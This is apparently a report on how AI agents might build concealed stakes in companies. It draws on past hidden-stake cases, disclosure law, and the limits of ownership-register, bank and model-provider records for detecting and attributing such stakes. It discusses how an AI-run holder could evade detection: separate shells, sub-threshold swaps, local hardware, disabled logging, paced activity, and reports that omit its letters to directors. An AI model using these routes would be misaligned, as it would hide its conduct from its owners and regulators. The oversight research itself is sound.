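Five of the six cases involved cash-settled contracts, which pay cash based on a share's price without delivering the share. The most common was the total return swap. Suppose an investor signs a swap with a bank on 1 million shares at $50. If the price rises to $60, the bank pays the investor $10 million, and if it falls to $40, the investor pays the bank the same amount. The investor also pays the bank a fee.

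The bank usually buys the 1 million shares itself, so that its gains on them cover what it may owe the investor. The bank then legally owns the shares and has the votes. But when the swap ends, the bank no longer needs the shares, and the investor is an obvious buyer. A swap can therefore keep shares available for a later bid without revealing the investor's name.

| Buyer and company | Position when it became public | How it came out | Result for the buyer |
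|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche in Volkswagen, 2008 | 42.6% in shares, 31.5% in options | Porsche's announcement | Court acquitted two former executives of market manipulation |
| Schaeffler in Continental, 2008 | About 36%, mostly swaps | Takeover bid | Regulator found no breach |
| TCI and 3G in CSX, 2007 | 8.3% in shares, roughly 12% in swaps | The funds' own filing | Court order not to break the rules again |
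| LVMH in Hermès, 2010 | 17.1%, including shares it was about to receive | LVMH's announcement | €8 million fine |
| Archegos in ViacomCBS and others, 2021 | Over half of ViacomCBS's freely traded shares, according to prosecutors | Banks' losses | Founder sentenced to 18 years for fraud and market manipulation |
| Elon Musk's trust in Twitter, 2022 | Over 9% in shares | The buyer's own filing | $1.5 million penalty |

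Porsche held cash-settled options on Volkswagen shares, and German law did not require it to report them. The public knew that Porsche was a large shareholder, but learned that it was close to controlling three quarters of the votes only when Porsche announced its position on 26 October 2008. The state of Lower Saxony owned another 20% of Volkswagen, so less than 6% of the shares remained for everyone else. Investors betting that the price would fall had borrowed and sold more shares than that, and had to buy them back. Volkswagen's share price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000 within two trading days.

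Schaeffler, a family-owned maker of bearings, directly held 2.97% of Continental, a much larger company. This was just under Germany's 3% disclosure threshold. Most of the rest of its position was in swaps arranged through Merrill Lynch. Continental complained to the German regulator, BaFin, which concluded in August 2008 that Schaeffler had not broken the disclosure rules, because the swaps gave it no right to demand the shares.

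CSX, an American railway company, sued TCI, a London hedge fund that had spread its CSX swaps among eight banks so that no bank would have to report a stake. Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in June 2008 that TCI had used the swaps to evade the reporting rules and should count as the owner of the CSX shares that the banks held. He also found that TCI and another fund, 3G, had been acting together since February 2007, about ten months before they reported it. But he found that the law did not allow him to cancel their votes, and their candidates won four of CSX's 12 board seats. The judges on an appeals court later could not agree on whether swaps count as ownership.

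LVMH, the French luxury group, built its position in Hermès through swaps with several banks, each for a stake below France's 5% disclosure threshold. The swaps were meant to pay out in cash, but LVMH later arranged to take shares instead. The French regulator, the AMF, opened an inquiry after LVMH announced its stake in October 2010 and fined the company in June 2013. In the meantime, LVMH kept its shares and bought more. It gave up nearly all of its stake of about 23% in a 2014 settlement.

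Archegos, which managed Bill Hwang's fortune, never disclosed its positions. It held similar swaps with several large banks, and each bank knew only about its own. In March 2021 the price of ViacomCBS fell, Archegos could not pay what it owed, and the banks rushed to sell the shares they had bought to cover the swaps. They lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Hwang was later sentenced to prison on charges of misleading the banks and manipulating share prices, not for failing to report a stake.

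### Europe closed the gap and America did not

The United Kingdom began counting cash-settled contracts towards its disclosure thresholds in 2009. Germany and France followed in 2012, and a 2013 EU directive extended the rule to every member state. The law would now require investors to disclose positions like those of Porsche and Schaeffler.

In the United States, the SEC proposed in 2022 to treat holders of certain cash-settled contracts as owners of the shares. The final rules shortened the filing deadlines but omitted this change, according to Anthony, a securities lawyer. Staff guidance of July 2026 confirmed that a standard swap does not make an investor the owner of the shares its bank holds, and is not by itself evidence of a scheme to avoid reporting. These conclusions can change if the investor tells the bank how to vote or arranges in advance to buy the shares.

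An American investor can still have an economic interest in 30% of a company through swaps without filing a Schedule 13D. A standard swap carries no votes, so an agent that wanted to put pressure on managers would get more from owning 4% of the shares. But the agent could use swaps to prepare a larger purchase, and managers who learned of the swaps might take the agent more seriously.

### The late report on Twitter

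In the Twitter case, the buyer filed late and needed no special contract. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how Elon Musk's wealth manager told a broker in January 2022 to buy Twitter shares for Musk's trust, but to stop short of 5%. In late February the broker repeatedly suggested getting legal advice on the reporting rules. In March the wealth manager told the broker to go past 5%, and the trust did so on 14 March. Under the rules at the time, the report was due ten days later.

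The trust already owned more than 7% by that deadline, and the delay up to then was legal. It spent more than $500 million on further shares before it filed on 4 April, 11 days late. Twitter's share price rose 27% that day. The SEC alleged that the trust had saved $150 million by buying before its stake was public.

The SEC sued Musk in January 2025. In May 2026 it added the trust to the case and agreed to drop Musk. The trust would pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*, reports that the judge approved the deal in July 2026 despite several "red flags". The SEC had given up its claim to the $150 million, and had never settled such a case with a trust alone. The SEC told the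 judge that the penalty was the largest ever for this kind of violation.

The largest penalty on record was therefore 1% of the alleged gain. With a penalty that small, an AI agent told only to maximise returns would find late filing profitable, so its owner would have to make sure it put obeying the law ahead of returns. Some European countries suspend voting rights, which would matter more than a fine to a holder who wants power over a company. In Germany, a shareholder cannot vote while a required report is missing. In France, the shares above the unreported threshold can lose their votes for two years after the holder reports.

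The current deadline of five business days would have required the Twitter report by 21 March, three days earlier. But five days is still enough time for an investor to buy many shares. Software can trade all day in many markets at once, so its purchases would be limited mainly by how many shares others were willing to sell.

### What brought the stakes to light

The buyers who disclosed their positions had practical reasons to do so. Schaeffler could not make a takeover bid in secret, and TCI needed other shareholders' votes to win board seats. Musk was about to join Twitter's board. Porsche said it was giving investors who had bet against Volkswagen a chance to close their positions. An agent that held 4% of many companies and wrote privately to their managers would have none of these reasons to disclose its stakes.

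Losses exposed Archegos because it had borrowed heavily and its positions were concentrated in a few companies. An agent could make the same mistake, especially if its owner rewarded it for high short-term returns. But an agent that bought ordinary shares with its owner's money could lose half that money without causing a bank any trouble.

Complaints by target companies are a more promising way to detect hidden stakes. Managers often know that a shareholder is pressing them before anyone else does, because a shareholder, including an AI agent, has to contact them to engage with the company. TCI met CSX's managers during 2007, and Musk told a Twitter director about his stake eight days before the public learned of it. However, CSX and Continental complained about known opponents who wanted control. A company that received polite letters from three small shareholders would have much less reason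 to go to court, and might not suspect that the shareholders were connected.

Regulators mostly investigated after the positions had come to light. BaFin and the AMF established what had happened and whether it was legal, but they did not discover the positions. Intermediaries knew more at an earlier stage. When the trust of Twitter's buyer passed 5%, the broker told the wealth manager that day, and each of Archegos's banks knew the size of its own swaps. If an agent used several brokers, none of them would know its total holding, but a regulator that collected their records could calculate it.

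These six cases also make hidden stakes look easier to detect than they are, because they include only stakes that were discovered. Nobody knows how many investors built similar positions and sold them undetected.

### Which rules still work when software decides?

The basic 5% rule works fairly well for AI-directed stakes because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. In an example from SEC staff guidance, a customer told a broker to buy up to 4.9% of a company, the broker bought more than 5% by mistake, and the customer still had to file. An owner whose AI agent went over 5% without permission would presumably have to file too. A shareholder who has handed all voting and selling decisions to an adviser must still report if the shareholder can take those powers back within 60 days, and most people who use an AI agent can switch it off much faster than that.

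The rule against evasive swaps is harder to apply because, under the guidance, the test is whether the investor "knew or was reckless in not knowing" that the swap would give a false impression. An owner who asked an agent to earn good returns might not know that the swap existed. A court could decide that leaving an agent unsupervised with a large sum was reckless, but there is no known ruling on this.

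The group test raises the hardest questions. The law, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*, requires investors to add up their holdings when they act as a "partnership, limited partnership, syndicate, or other group". The SEC's staff says that shareholders who jointly hire an adviser to talk a company out of issuing new shares are a group, and they must report their holdings if they own more than 5% between them.

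In October 2026 the SEC published a report on its investigation of Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses large emitters of greenhouse gases to change. In 2021 the coalition had drawn its members' attention to the board election at ExxonMobil, in which Engine No. 1 won three seats. More than five years after that vote, the SEC reported no violations but expressed "serious concerns". Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that the report covers implied coordination through an intermediary as well as open agreements.

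Hunter (2026) explains in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers* how the report distinguishes a group from investors who act independently. An agreement need not be explicit. If a coalition singles out an election and its members lobby one another and then vote the same way, this could be circumstantial evidence of an agreement. Investors who reach the same decision independently are not a group, even if their votes match exactly. A member's statement that it votes independently counts only if its conduct is consistent with that statement.

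The group test is unnecessary when one person's agent buys through several shell companies, because that person has indirect power over all the shares and must count them together. It is also unnecessary when an investment firm's agent has full discretion over many clients' shares, because the firm has the power to vote them. The law covers both cases, but the connection between the holdings is hard to find.

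Disclosure rules have a gap when unrelated investors each run their own copy of the same model. Suppose 20 investors own 2% of a company each, and all 20 copies vote against the chair. Together they hold 40% of the votes, but no person or firm controls the total and nobody has agreed to anything. Under the SEC's reasoning this is independent parallel voting, so nobody has to report. The European rule probably wouldn't apply either, since it covers investors who have agreed to pursue a lasting common policy towards the company's management.

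If the copies instead exchanged messages and settled on a common plan, a court might hold that the 20 owners had made an agreement through their software, even if none of them knew about it, because American law generally treats a program as the tool of whoever uses it. The evidence would be in those messages, and a regulator would need some reason to ask for them.

Hunter reports that an executive order of December 2025 told the SEC to examine whether proxy advisers can turn their clients into a group. If the SEC decides that they can, it could apply the same reasoning to investors who follow the same AI model. That would close the reporting gap, but it could also require thousands of investors who have never heard of one another to report as a group, and many would have no way to find out who the other members were.

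## What can ownership and transaction records reveal?

Share registers, company filings and bank records can show that a stake exists, and sometimes that one party is behind several stakes. They work best on owners who leave other traces, such as a shared address or bank account. Researchers have tested searches of these records only on human owners and ordinary companies. A search for AI-run companies would probably flag far more ordinary companies than AI-run ones.

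An analyst could work through the records in the order below.

| Step | Finding it supports |
|---|---|
| Match names and addresses across registers | Linkage, if two entries describe the same holder |
| Build a graph of who owns whom | Existence of direct stakes |
| Calculate ultimate holdings | Existence of indirect stakes |
| Look for circular chains | Linkage between the companies in the loop |
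| Look for shared agents and addresses | Linkage, but only weakly |
| Look for bursts of incorporation | Linkage, but only weakly |
| Compare trades and votes | Linkage, once the analyst has ruled out coincidence and common causes |

### Matching names and addresses

The same holder can appear in several registers under different spellings. Knobel and Seabarron (2020) mention that the anti-corruption group Global Witness found 500 ways of writing "British" in the UK's register of beneficial owners. Software handles spelling variants fairly well, but common names are harder. The UK register publishes only an owner's month and year of birth, and owners often give different addresses for different companies, so an analyst can't always tell whether two entries describe the same person.

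Companies with the same owner may have completely different names. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested how well software can match subsidiaries to their parent companies. The data came from suppliers to the US government, which report their ultimate parent when they register. The best of five methods found every link between companies with identical names, 49.9% of links where the names shared a distinctive word, and only 4.2% where they shared no such word. For example, HEICO owns Blue Aerospace, but nothing in either name suggests this.

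The software missed most of these links before it compared any names. A country with 5 million companies has about 12.5 trillion possible pairs, too many to check, so matching software first selects pairs that look promising. Gupta tried seven ways of selecting them, which together picked out only 6.8% of the linked pairs with unrelated names. A better matching model would not help with the other 93.2%, because those pairs would never reach it. These suppliers had openly reported their parents, so an owner who wanted to stay hidden would be even harder to find.

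Documents that state a connection between companies are more useful than the companies' names. Listed American companies file lists of their subsidiaries with the SEC, and Gupta found that these lists confirmed 64.2% of the links between companies with unrelated names. Language models can help extract such connections from text. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a system that reads Switzerland's official company notices, which are written in German, French or Italian and numbered about 7 million over seven years.

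Official records can also contradict each other. Gupta compared two government sources for the same supplier registrations and found that they listed substantively different parents in 18.5% of 248 cases.

### Building the graph and adding up holdings

An ownership graph represents each person or company as a point and each shareholding as a line between two points. Software can follow the lines through any number of companies, then use the integrated ownership formula to add up each owner's direct and indirect stakes. This can reveal an indirect stake that no single register lists, as long as the records contain every link in the chain.

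Even one of the world's most open registers is missing many ownership links. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom’s People with Significant Control register*, analysed data on 6.1 million British companies and other entities. About 1.2 million of them, or 20%, listed no individual as an owner, and most of those had no ownership record at all. Some had probably broken the rules, while others lawfully had nobody above the 25% reporting threshold.

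The register also gives holdings in broad bands. Suppose a woman has "25–50%" of company A, which has "25–50%" of company B. Her share of B's profits through A could be from about 6% to 25%. In one extreme case, 41 people each reported having 25–50% of the votes in the same company, which is impossible. Software can easily catch an error that large, but not a false entry that adds up.

Stakes too small for the register appear only in companies' lists of shareholders. Jofre and Knobel report that Britain keeps these lists separately, in a form that software can't easily read. According to Transparency International EU, fees and one-at-a-time downloads make it hard for outsiders to build an ownership graph in much of the European Union.

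### Loops, shared agents and bursts

In 2018, Global Witness and volunteer data scientists searched more than 10 million British company records for suspicious patterns. They found 328 companies in circular structures. A loop of this kind is good evidence that the companies in it are connected.

Shared details were much more common. More than 208,000 companies had their address at a "company factory", a place where thousands of companies are registered and little real business seems to happen. Only 31 owners controlled more than 100 companies each, and together they controlled more than 9,000.

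Some of these clues led to real connections. At a business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 registered companies said they had no owner who met the reporting threshold. One man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion was a director of 761 of these companies. But the person with the most companies in Jofre and Knobel's data, 1,296, had links to an agent that sells ready-made companies, which may have nothing to do with each other once different customers have bought them.

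Bursts of incorporation have the same weakness. If someone forms 30 companies on one day, they may be for one customer or for many. Global Witness reports that one British agent registers around 10,000 companies a year, or about 40 every working day, for many different customers. A burst is much more informative if the new companies later buy shares in the same firms.

Company closures can be informative too. According to Transparency International EU, 2020 was the first year in which more companies left Luxembourg's company register than joined it. The country had set up its public register of beneficial owners the year before, and some owners may have closed companies to avoid being named. A regulator that kept the old records could ask who had owned the closed companies.

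Global Witness also found that 2,682 companies had at least three warning signs. It stressed that a warning sign is only a reason to look further. Nobody can calculate the method's error rate without knowing how many of these companies had done anything wrong.

### Holders that trade or vote alike

Matching behaviour can link holders whose names and addresses have nothing in common. Suppose two shell companies each trade on 10 of the year's 250 trading days. If they chose the days independently and at random, they would share 0.4 days on average, and an overlap of eight days would be very unlikely.

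But real investors don't choose days at random. Both companies might buy whenever a firm publishes its results, or they might use separate copies of the same AI model. An analyst who compares every pair of shareholders will also find coincidences. With 10,000 shareholders there are about 50 million pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up about 50 times.

Votes need similar care because most proposals pass easily. Two shareholders who each support 95% of proposals, and decide independently, will agree about 90% of the time. Shared opposition is more revealing because these two would both oppose only two or three proposals in 1,000. Thirty shared objections in that many votes would need an explanation, though it could be innocent, such as a proxy adviser that both follow.

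Analysts also need access to trading records. *Needles in a haystack* (2025) uses network analysis of public SEC filings to look for insider trading. Directors and senior executives have to report their trades in these filings, but most shareholders don't. To compare the trades of small shell companies, a regulator would have to get records from their brokers.

### Can software find an owner whom the records leave out?

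Leaked records from offshore companies can help test whether hidden owners can be identified, because they name some owners who do not appear in public registers. In *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, Bingham (2026) used data from leaks such as the Panama Papers, covering about 814,000 companies and other entities. He removed all 84,172 links between companies and their beneficial owners, then tested whether software could recover them from the remaining links to directors, addresses and agents. For each company, the software had to choose between the real owner and a similar decoy, so guessing would be right half the time.

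| Owner's other links in the data | Score (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2–3 | 67% |
| 4–7 | 75% |
| 41 or more | 96% |

About a fifth of the owners had no other links, and the software's answers for them were guesses. Bingham proved that no method based on the shape of the network can do better. Swapping two owners with no other links leaves the rest of the network the same, so any such method must give them the same score, even if it uses a more capable AI model.

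Other links were not always enough. In the Pandora Papers, owners often had links to addresses and agents that served companies other than their own, and the software did little better than chance. Names helped in only about 7% of cases. Of the owners with no other links, 94.6% had a name that appeared nowhere else in the data.

Bingham also shows that a careless test can easily make such software look good. When he chose decoys that already had links to the company, the score rose from about 58% to 99%, because the software had learned to pick the candidate with no visible connection as the hidden owner. Regulators should be sceptical of products marketed as able to unmask owners unless the seller can explain how it chose the decoys in its tests.

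An AI system that used a separate shell company for each stake, with no shared details, would be as hard to find as the owners with no other links. Bingham instead recommends investigating the agents that set up companies. The busiest 1% of these agents accounted for 62.7% of the links between agents and companies, so a regulator could cover much of the market by demanding the client files of relatively few firms.

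### Do the agents know who their customers are?

Company-formation agents' client files are useful only if the agents asked their customers for identification. In practice, the international rules on beneficial owners depend on these checks. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents ask for identification by posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to buy shell companies. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking the price and which identity documents they would have to provide.

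Of the agents that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Many agents never replied, so a customer would have had to contact about 12 agents to get one offer of an untraceable company. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries. In the United States, 41.5% of the agents that replied required no identification, compared with 16.5% in the mainly non-American sample.

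The researchers randomly assigned customer profiles to see whether agents were more careful with risky customers. Emails from a consultant with apparent links to terrorist financing got an offer without identity checks 5.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary consultant. Agents showed this caution mostly by not replying.

A second round in 2020–21 found no improvement. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report that 10% of emails led to an offer without identity checks, up from 8.7% a decade earlier. They caution that the difference is small and that the two rounds covered different sets of agents.

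The experiment's invented consultants existed only as email accounts. An AI agent could also have an email account, so it could plausibly get a company without a human identity, though nobody has tested this. After receiving an offer, the buyer would still need a bank or brokerage account to have a working company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies for *Banking bad?* and asked internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. They report that the banks, like the agents who offered companies, paid remarkably little attention to how risky the customer seemed.

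If an agent never asked who its customer was, its files cannot identify the owner. An investigator would then have to follow the money.

### What banks can see

Payments can be some of the best evidence that shell companies are linked, because money from the same source can connect companies that have nothing else in common. An investigator may need records from several banks, though, as with Archegos.

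Banks already use software to flag suspicious payments, though it looks for crime rather than influence over companies. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites estimates that 95–98% of these alerts are false. Staff have to review each one, so a bank would be reluctant to add another source of alerts.

Newer systems use much more information about each customer. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. It calculates more than 280 measures of a customer's behaviour over periods such as 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Its developers trained it on 1,680 confirmed mules, 496 customers whom investigators had cleared, and enough other customers to make five for every mule. Mules are much rarer than that in practice, so results on such data would not show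 how many false alarms the system would raise across a whole bank.

Mules and nominees both act in their own names for someone else. But the mule detector relies on bursts of activity and changes in behaviour over a few months. A nominee who buys shares and keeps them for years might show neither.

### How accurate are the detectors?

Two large European studies measured the error rates of software that looks for suspicious companies. In one, *A machine learning approach for the detection of firms*, Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi (2024) trained a model to recognise Italian companies linked to organised crime, using company accounts and data on bank debts, employees, owners and directors. The model caught 76% of the linked companies but also flagged 26% of the supposedly lawful ones.

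Some of the labels behind these percentages may be wrong. The researchers counted 28,570 companies as linked to crime, most of them because an owner or director had appeared in an investigation related to organised crime. Courts had seized or confiscated only a few hundred. The companies labelled lawful were a random sample, so some may have had undiscovered criminal links.

Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, looked at ownership structures instead, scoring about 3.06 million companies in nine European countries for unusual complexity, links to high-risk countries, and owners such as trusts that hide the people behind them. Their model flagged 81% of the sanctioned companies. Slides on the same project published by CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, give similar results, with 83.3% of sanctioned companies flagged and 12.8% of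 the others wrongly flagged. At that error rate, screening all 3.06 million companies would produce almost 400,000 false alarms.

The slides also report that about 83% of the flagged companies were real cases. But the test seems to have used roughly equal numbers of sanctioned and other companies. If only one company in 1,000 were under sanctions, fewer than 1% of the flagged companies would be real cases. *Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024), a later study of 2.6 million companies, again found that ownership structure helps to predict financial crime. The signal therefore seems real, though it is too weak to identify offenders by itself.

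Confirmed examples are scarce even for ordinary fraud. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a Chilean study of false invoices that had data on 582,161 firms but labels for only 1,692. There are no confirmed examples of hidden AI-run companies.

Software can also look for unusual cases without labeled examples, but this may work badly. In an experiment in *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), one such method did so poorly that investigators would have found more money laundering by checking the transactions it rated least suspicious. The review suggests running several models together, each designed for a different pattern.

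### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 5 million companies and AI agents run 500 of them. A test catches 90% of the AI-run companies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds 450 AI-run companies but also flags about 50,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged companies is AI-run. If each flagged company took a working day to check, one investigator would need more than 200 years.

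This hypothetical test is much better than the real ones. A test with the Italian model's error rates would find 380 AI-run companies in the country and wrongly flag 1.3 million others.

A second test could help a great deal if it were as accurate as the first and independent of it. If investigators checked only the companies that failed both, they would be looking at 405 AI-run companies and about 500 ordinary ones, so almost half the alarms would be correct.

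Independent here means that when one test flags an ordinary company, the other test is no more likely to flag that company than any other ordinary company. Real tests rarely meet this condition. A property fund, for example, may set up a separate company for each of its buildings, all at the same address and on the same day. Tests for shared addresses and for bursts of incorporation would both flag these companies, for the same innocent reason. If half of the 50,000 false alarms were companies like these, and the second test flagged all of them too, about 25,000 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

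Tests that use different kinds of records are more likely to be independent. For example, a company's ownership structure probably has little to do with whether it pays for large amounts of computing, so a test that combined the two might exclude many property funds.

Investigators could also begin with a smaller group in which AI-run companies are more common. Suppose they looked only at 2,000 shareholders of important firms, 20 of them run by AI agents. The original test would find 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 20 others, few enough for a small team to check by hand. Choosing the right group is difficult because nobody knows where AI-run shareholders are most common.

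### Methods that learned from human fraud

All these detectors were trained on data about people who broke the law, but an AI-run company might gain influence without breaking any. Earlier research cited by Cariello and colleagues found that companies linked to the mafia tend to have more debt and more cash than lawful ones. An AI-run company that invests its owner's money in shares need not have either, and it would not be on a sanctions list.

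Lawful businesses also show many of the patterns that investigators look for. Jofre and colleagues note that pharmaceutical, mining and oil companies often have several layers of holding companies. The largest connected network that Global Witness found in the British register had more than 100 firms and included private investment companies. Findley and colleagues note that most shell companies serve legal purposes, such as holding assets.

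Better training data may become available if Delaware creates its publicly labelled Artificial Intelligence Companies. Researchers could then measure whether these companies trade, vote or form subsidiaries differently from companies run by people. But companies that disclose their AI managers might behave differently from companies that hide them, so a detector trained on the first group could still miss the second.

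## How could a stake be traced to the AI system behind it?

To attribute a stake to an AI agent, an investigator needs records of what produced the decisions to buy, sell or vote. Model providers, the companies that run AI models for customers, hold some of these records, and others are on the shareholder's own computers. Banks and brokers record who their customer is and what the customer traded, but these records look much the same whether a person or an agent made the decisions. Nobody currently combines the banks' and brokers' records with the records of what produced the decisions.

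### Twelve traces of AI activity

Bollinger and colleagues list twelve observable traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rate each for feasibility (how easily an analyst could detect it in practice) and value (how much it would reveal). The ratings are judgments based on published research and the team's 14 expert interviews, and the team had no confirmed case to test them against. None of the twelve traces specifically concerns shareholdings. The table gives the six that seem most relevant, with a last column, not taken from the researchers' work, that applies them to shareholders.

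| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Possible sign in a shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output out of proportion to the task | High | High | A holder of 0.1% sends the board a long analysis of every proposal |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High | A shell company with no staff contacts a provider all day |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High | An agent's reports to its owner omit its letters to directors |
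| Regulatory filings and similar records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | A fund's voting changes abruptly |
| Habits in setting up websites and servers | Medium | Medium | Several shell companies' websites share the same odd wording |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | A holder votes on hundreds of proposals within a minute |

The three experts who assessed behavioural clues all considered disproportionate output the most reliable. People usually do no more than a goal requires because work takes effort, while an agent may have no reason to stop. One expert gave the example of an attacker hiding malicious code, where an AI system might disguise the whole program when a person would disguise only one function. The closest equivalent among shareholders would be one with a tiny stake that researches every director of every company it invests in. But an analyst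 with an AI assistant could produce the same research, so it would be evidence that AI did the work, not that AI made the decisions.

Many regulatory filings are public and go back decades, so an analyst can look for when an institution's behaviour changed. Suppose a fund opposed about 5% of directors every year for ten years, then 20% in the year after it bought an AI voting tool. The timing would suggest that the tool caused the increase, but a new head of the voting team could have had the same effect.

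An account's pace of activity is weak evidence that an AI system runs it. One agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but an agent could easily limit its activity to office hours. Ordinary trading programs also run all day, so constant activity is even weaker evidence in share trading than elsewhere.

Investigators find it suspicious when a person has no online history, which could help them identify an invented director of a shell company. But this could also cast suspicion on a real person who values privacy, and AI systems can already create a false history for an invented one.

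People can also be mistaken for AI. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network built for AI agents where people seem to have operated or directed many of the accounts. An investment firm could exaggerate its use of AI to attract clients.

A software engineer the team interviewed thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, since both use the same devices and websites. The engineer recommended investigating agents as if they were human suspects. This is sensible advice for shareholdings, because a stake above 5% or a hidden agreement between shareholders is worth investigating whoever is behind it. Investigators can wait to ask whether an AI agent was involved until they have the power to demand records.

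### What model providers can see

The most capable AI models need at least eight to sixteen specialised chips to run, and some need more than 70. Most users therefore send their requests to one of a few providers. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring this traffic was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

Requests to AI providers are encrypted, so an outside observer can see that a computer contacted a provider, and when, but not what the request contained. Many businesses now use AI models, so traffic volume alone reveals little. Constant traffic from a shell company with no employees would be more informative than the same traffic from an investment firm. British internet companies already have to keep a year of records, and Bollinger and colleagues suggest checking whether analysts could lawfully study them in anonymous, aggregated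 form. Such a study would test the method, but it could not identify a particular shareholder because the data would be anonymous.

A provider's logs can reveal far more, because every step of an agent's reasoning produces a request. A log might contain the instruction to build up a stake, the agent's reasons for choosing the company and the text of a letter to its chair. However, some providers let business customers turn off logging of requests and answers, and delete any records the provider has already kept.

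The shareholder that uses the agent may keep trace files, which can record the agent's reasoning and every tool it used, so the best evidence could be on the shareholder's own servers. A shareholder who suspects that the agent is exceeding its instructions can compare the agent's reports with the messages it sent. An outside investigator would need a court order or similar power to get the files, and would first have to know which shareholder to ask.

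Some businesses instead buy a ready-made agent from a software company, which may serve hundreds of clients. Each client sees only its own activity, but the company can see patterns across all its clients. If the agent advised 20 unrelated shareholders to oppose the same director, the company could find this in its records, though according to Bollinger and colleagues it has no obligation to tell anyone.

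An agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware leaves almost no trace elsewhere. The engineer quoted above said that models running on computers worth less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". That limit matters less for shareholdings than for other uses of AI, since an owner who can pay $10 million for a stake can also afford much better hardware. Buying the hardware would leave a record, but many companies buy such hardware for other reasons.

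Payments to a provider may not stand out either. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, costing about $75. That is about $27,000 a year, or 0.27% of a $10 million portfolio, and it would look like an ordinary software bill on a bank statement. Anyone searching for unusually large computing bills would probably find AI developers before finding AI-directed stakes.

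### What banks and brokers can see

Banks look for the human being behind each corporate customer. Knobel (2026), in *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information*, sets out the usual three steps, which are the same as for ownership registers, and adds, "Easier said than done". As with the registers, none of the steps includes checking whether software makes the customer's decisions.

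American brokers must have a written programme for identifying their customers. A lender that deals with a limited liability company may also telephone its managers or ask for a board resolution. These checks establish that a person has authority to act for the company, but they don't detect an AI agent that later logs in with that person's password. A broker may notice that orders arrive through an automated connection, but ordinary trading programs use the same kind of connection.

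Governments already combine some of these records for tax purposes. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* explains that tax authorities in most countries can obtain taxpayer information from financial institutions. Countries also automatically exchange account information, including the names of the people who control companies, using a definition close to the one for beneficial owners. A tax authority could discover that one woman controls three shell companies with accounts in three countries. This would help link the companies to each other, but the exchanged information includes nothing about AI models.

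### Why nobody joins the records

Suppose a provider's log shows that a customer's agent decided at 10:02 to buy 40,000 shares in a manufacturer, and a broker's log shows that a shell company ordered exactly that number at 10:03. One match could be a coincidence, but 50 in a row would be strong evidence that the agent directs the shell company's stake. If the agent's decisions also matched the orders of two other shell companies, the same records would link all three. Finding these matches would require both logs, because the provider can't see the orders and the broker can't see the agent's reasoning.

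Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines these sources to look for AI systems outside human control. The public bodies responsible for oversight lack the data, and the companies that hold it have no duty and often no incentive to share it. The companies' logs may also contain trade secrets and private details from customers' requests, so a general duty to hand them over would expose many people who had done nothing suspicious.

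One of the researchers' interviewees thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic solution. The researchers, however, consider compulsory disclosure politically unrealistic for now, and recommend voluntary sharing modelled on the groups in which financial firms exchange warnings about fraud. Members would report signs of unusual activity without handing over the underlying data. The financial groups took years to become useful, though.

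The paper also proposes an independent international monitoring body, which would cost about $50 million over its first two or three years and be funded mainly by charitable foundations. It could study filings, incident reports and other open sources. It would have no power to demand logs, so it could identify suspicious shareholders but could rarely prove that an AI agent was directing their stakes. A securities regulator already investigating a stake could do more because it can demand the broker's records and then try to obtain the provider's.

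### Identifiers for agents

An investigator would not need to match logs if each order had a label identifying the agent behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a model. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. If brokers stored these identifiers with their orders, a regulator could ask the provider which customer was using the agent. This would mainly help with attribution, but it would also help with linkage if several shareholders' orders led back to one customer.

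The identifiers would create a detailed record of what people's agents do for them, and providers, hackers or governments could misuse it. Using a separate identifier for each conversation would limit what a broker could learn, but would make it harder to connect one agent's purchases without the provider's help.

The main weakness of agent identifiers is that an agent can trade without showing one. If it uses its owner's browser and password, the broker has no reason to ask for an identifier. A model running on its owner's hardware might not have one. Identifiers would therefore work best for owners who aren't trying to conceal their agents' trades. They would also help such owners find out which agent had made an unauthorised purchase.

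### How many agents are there?

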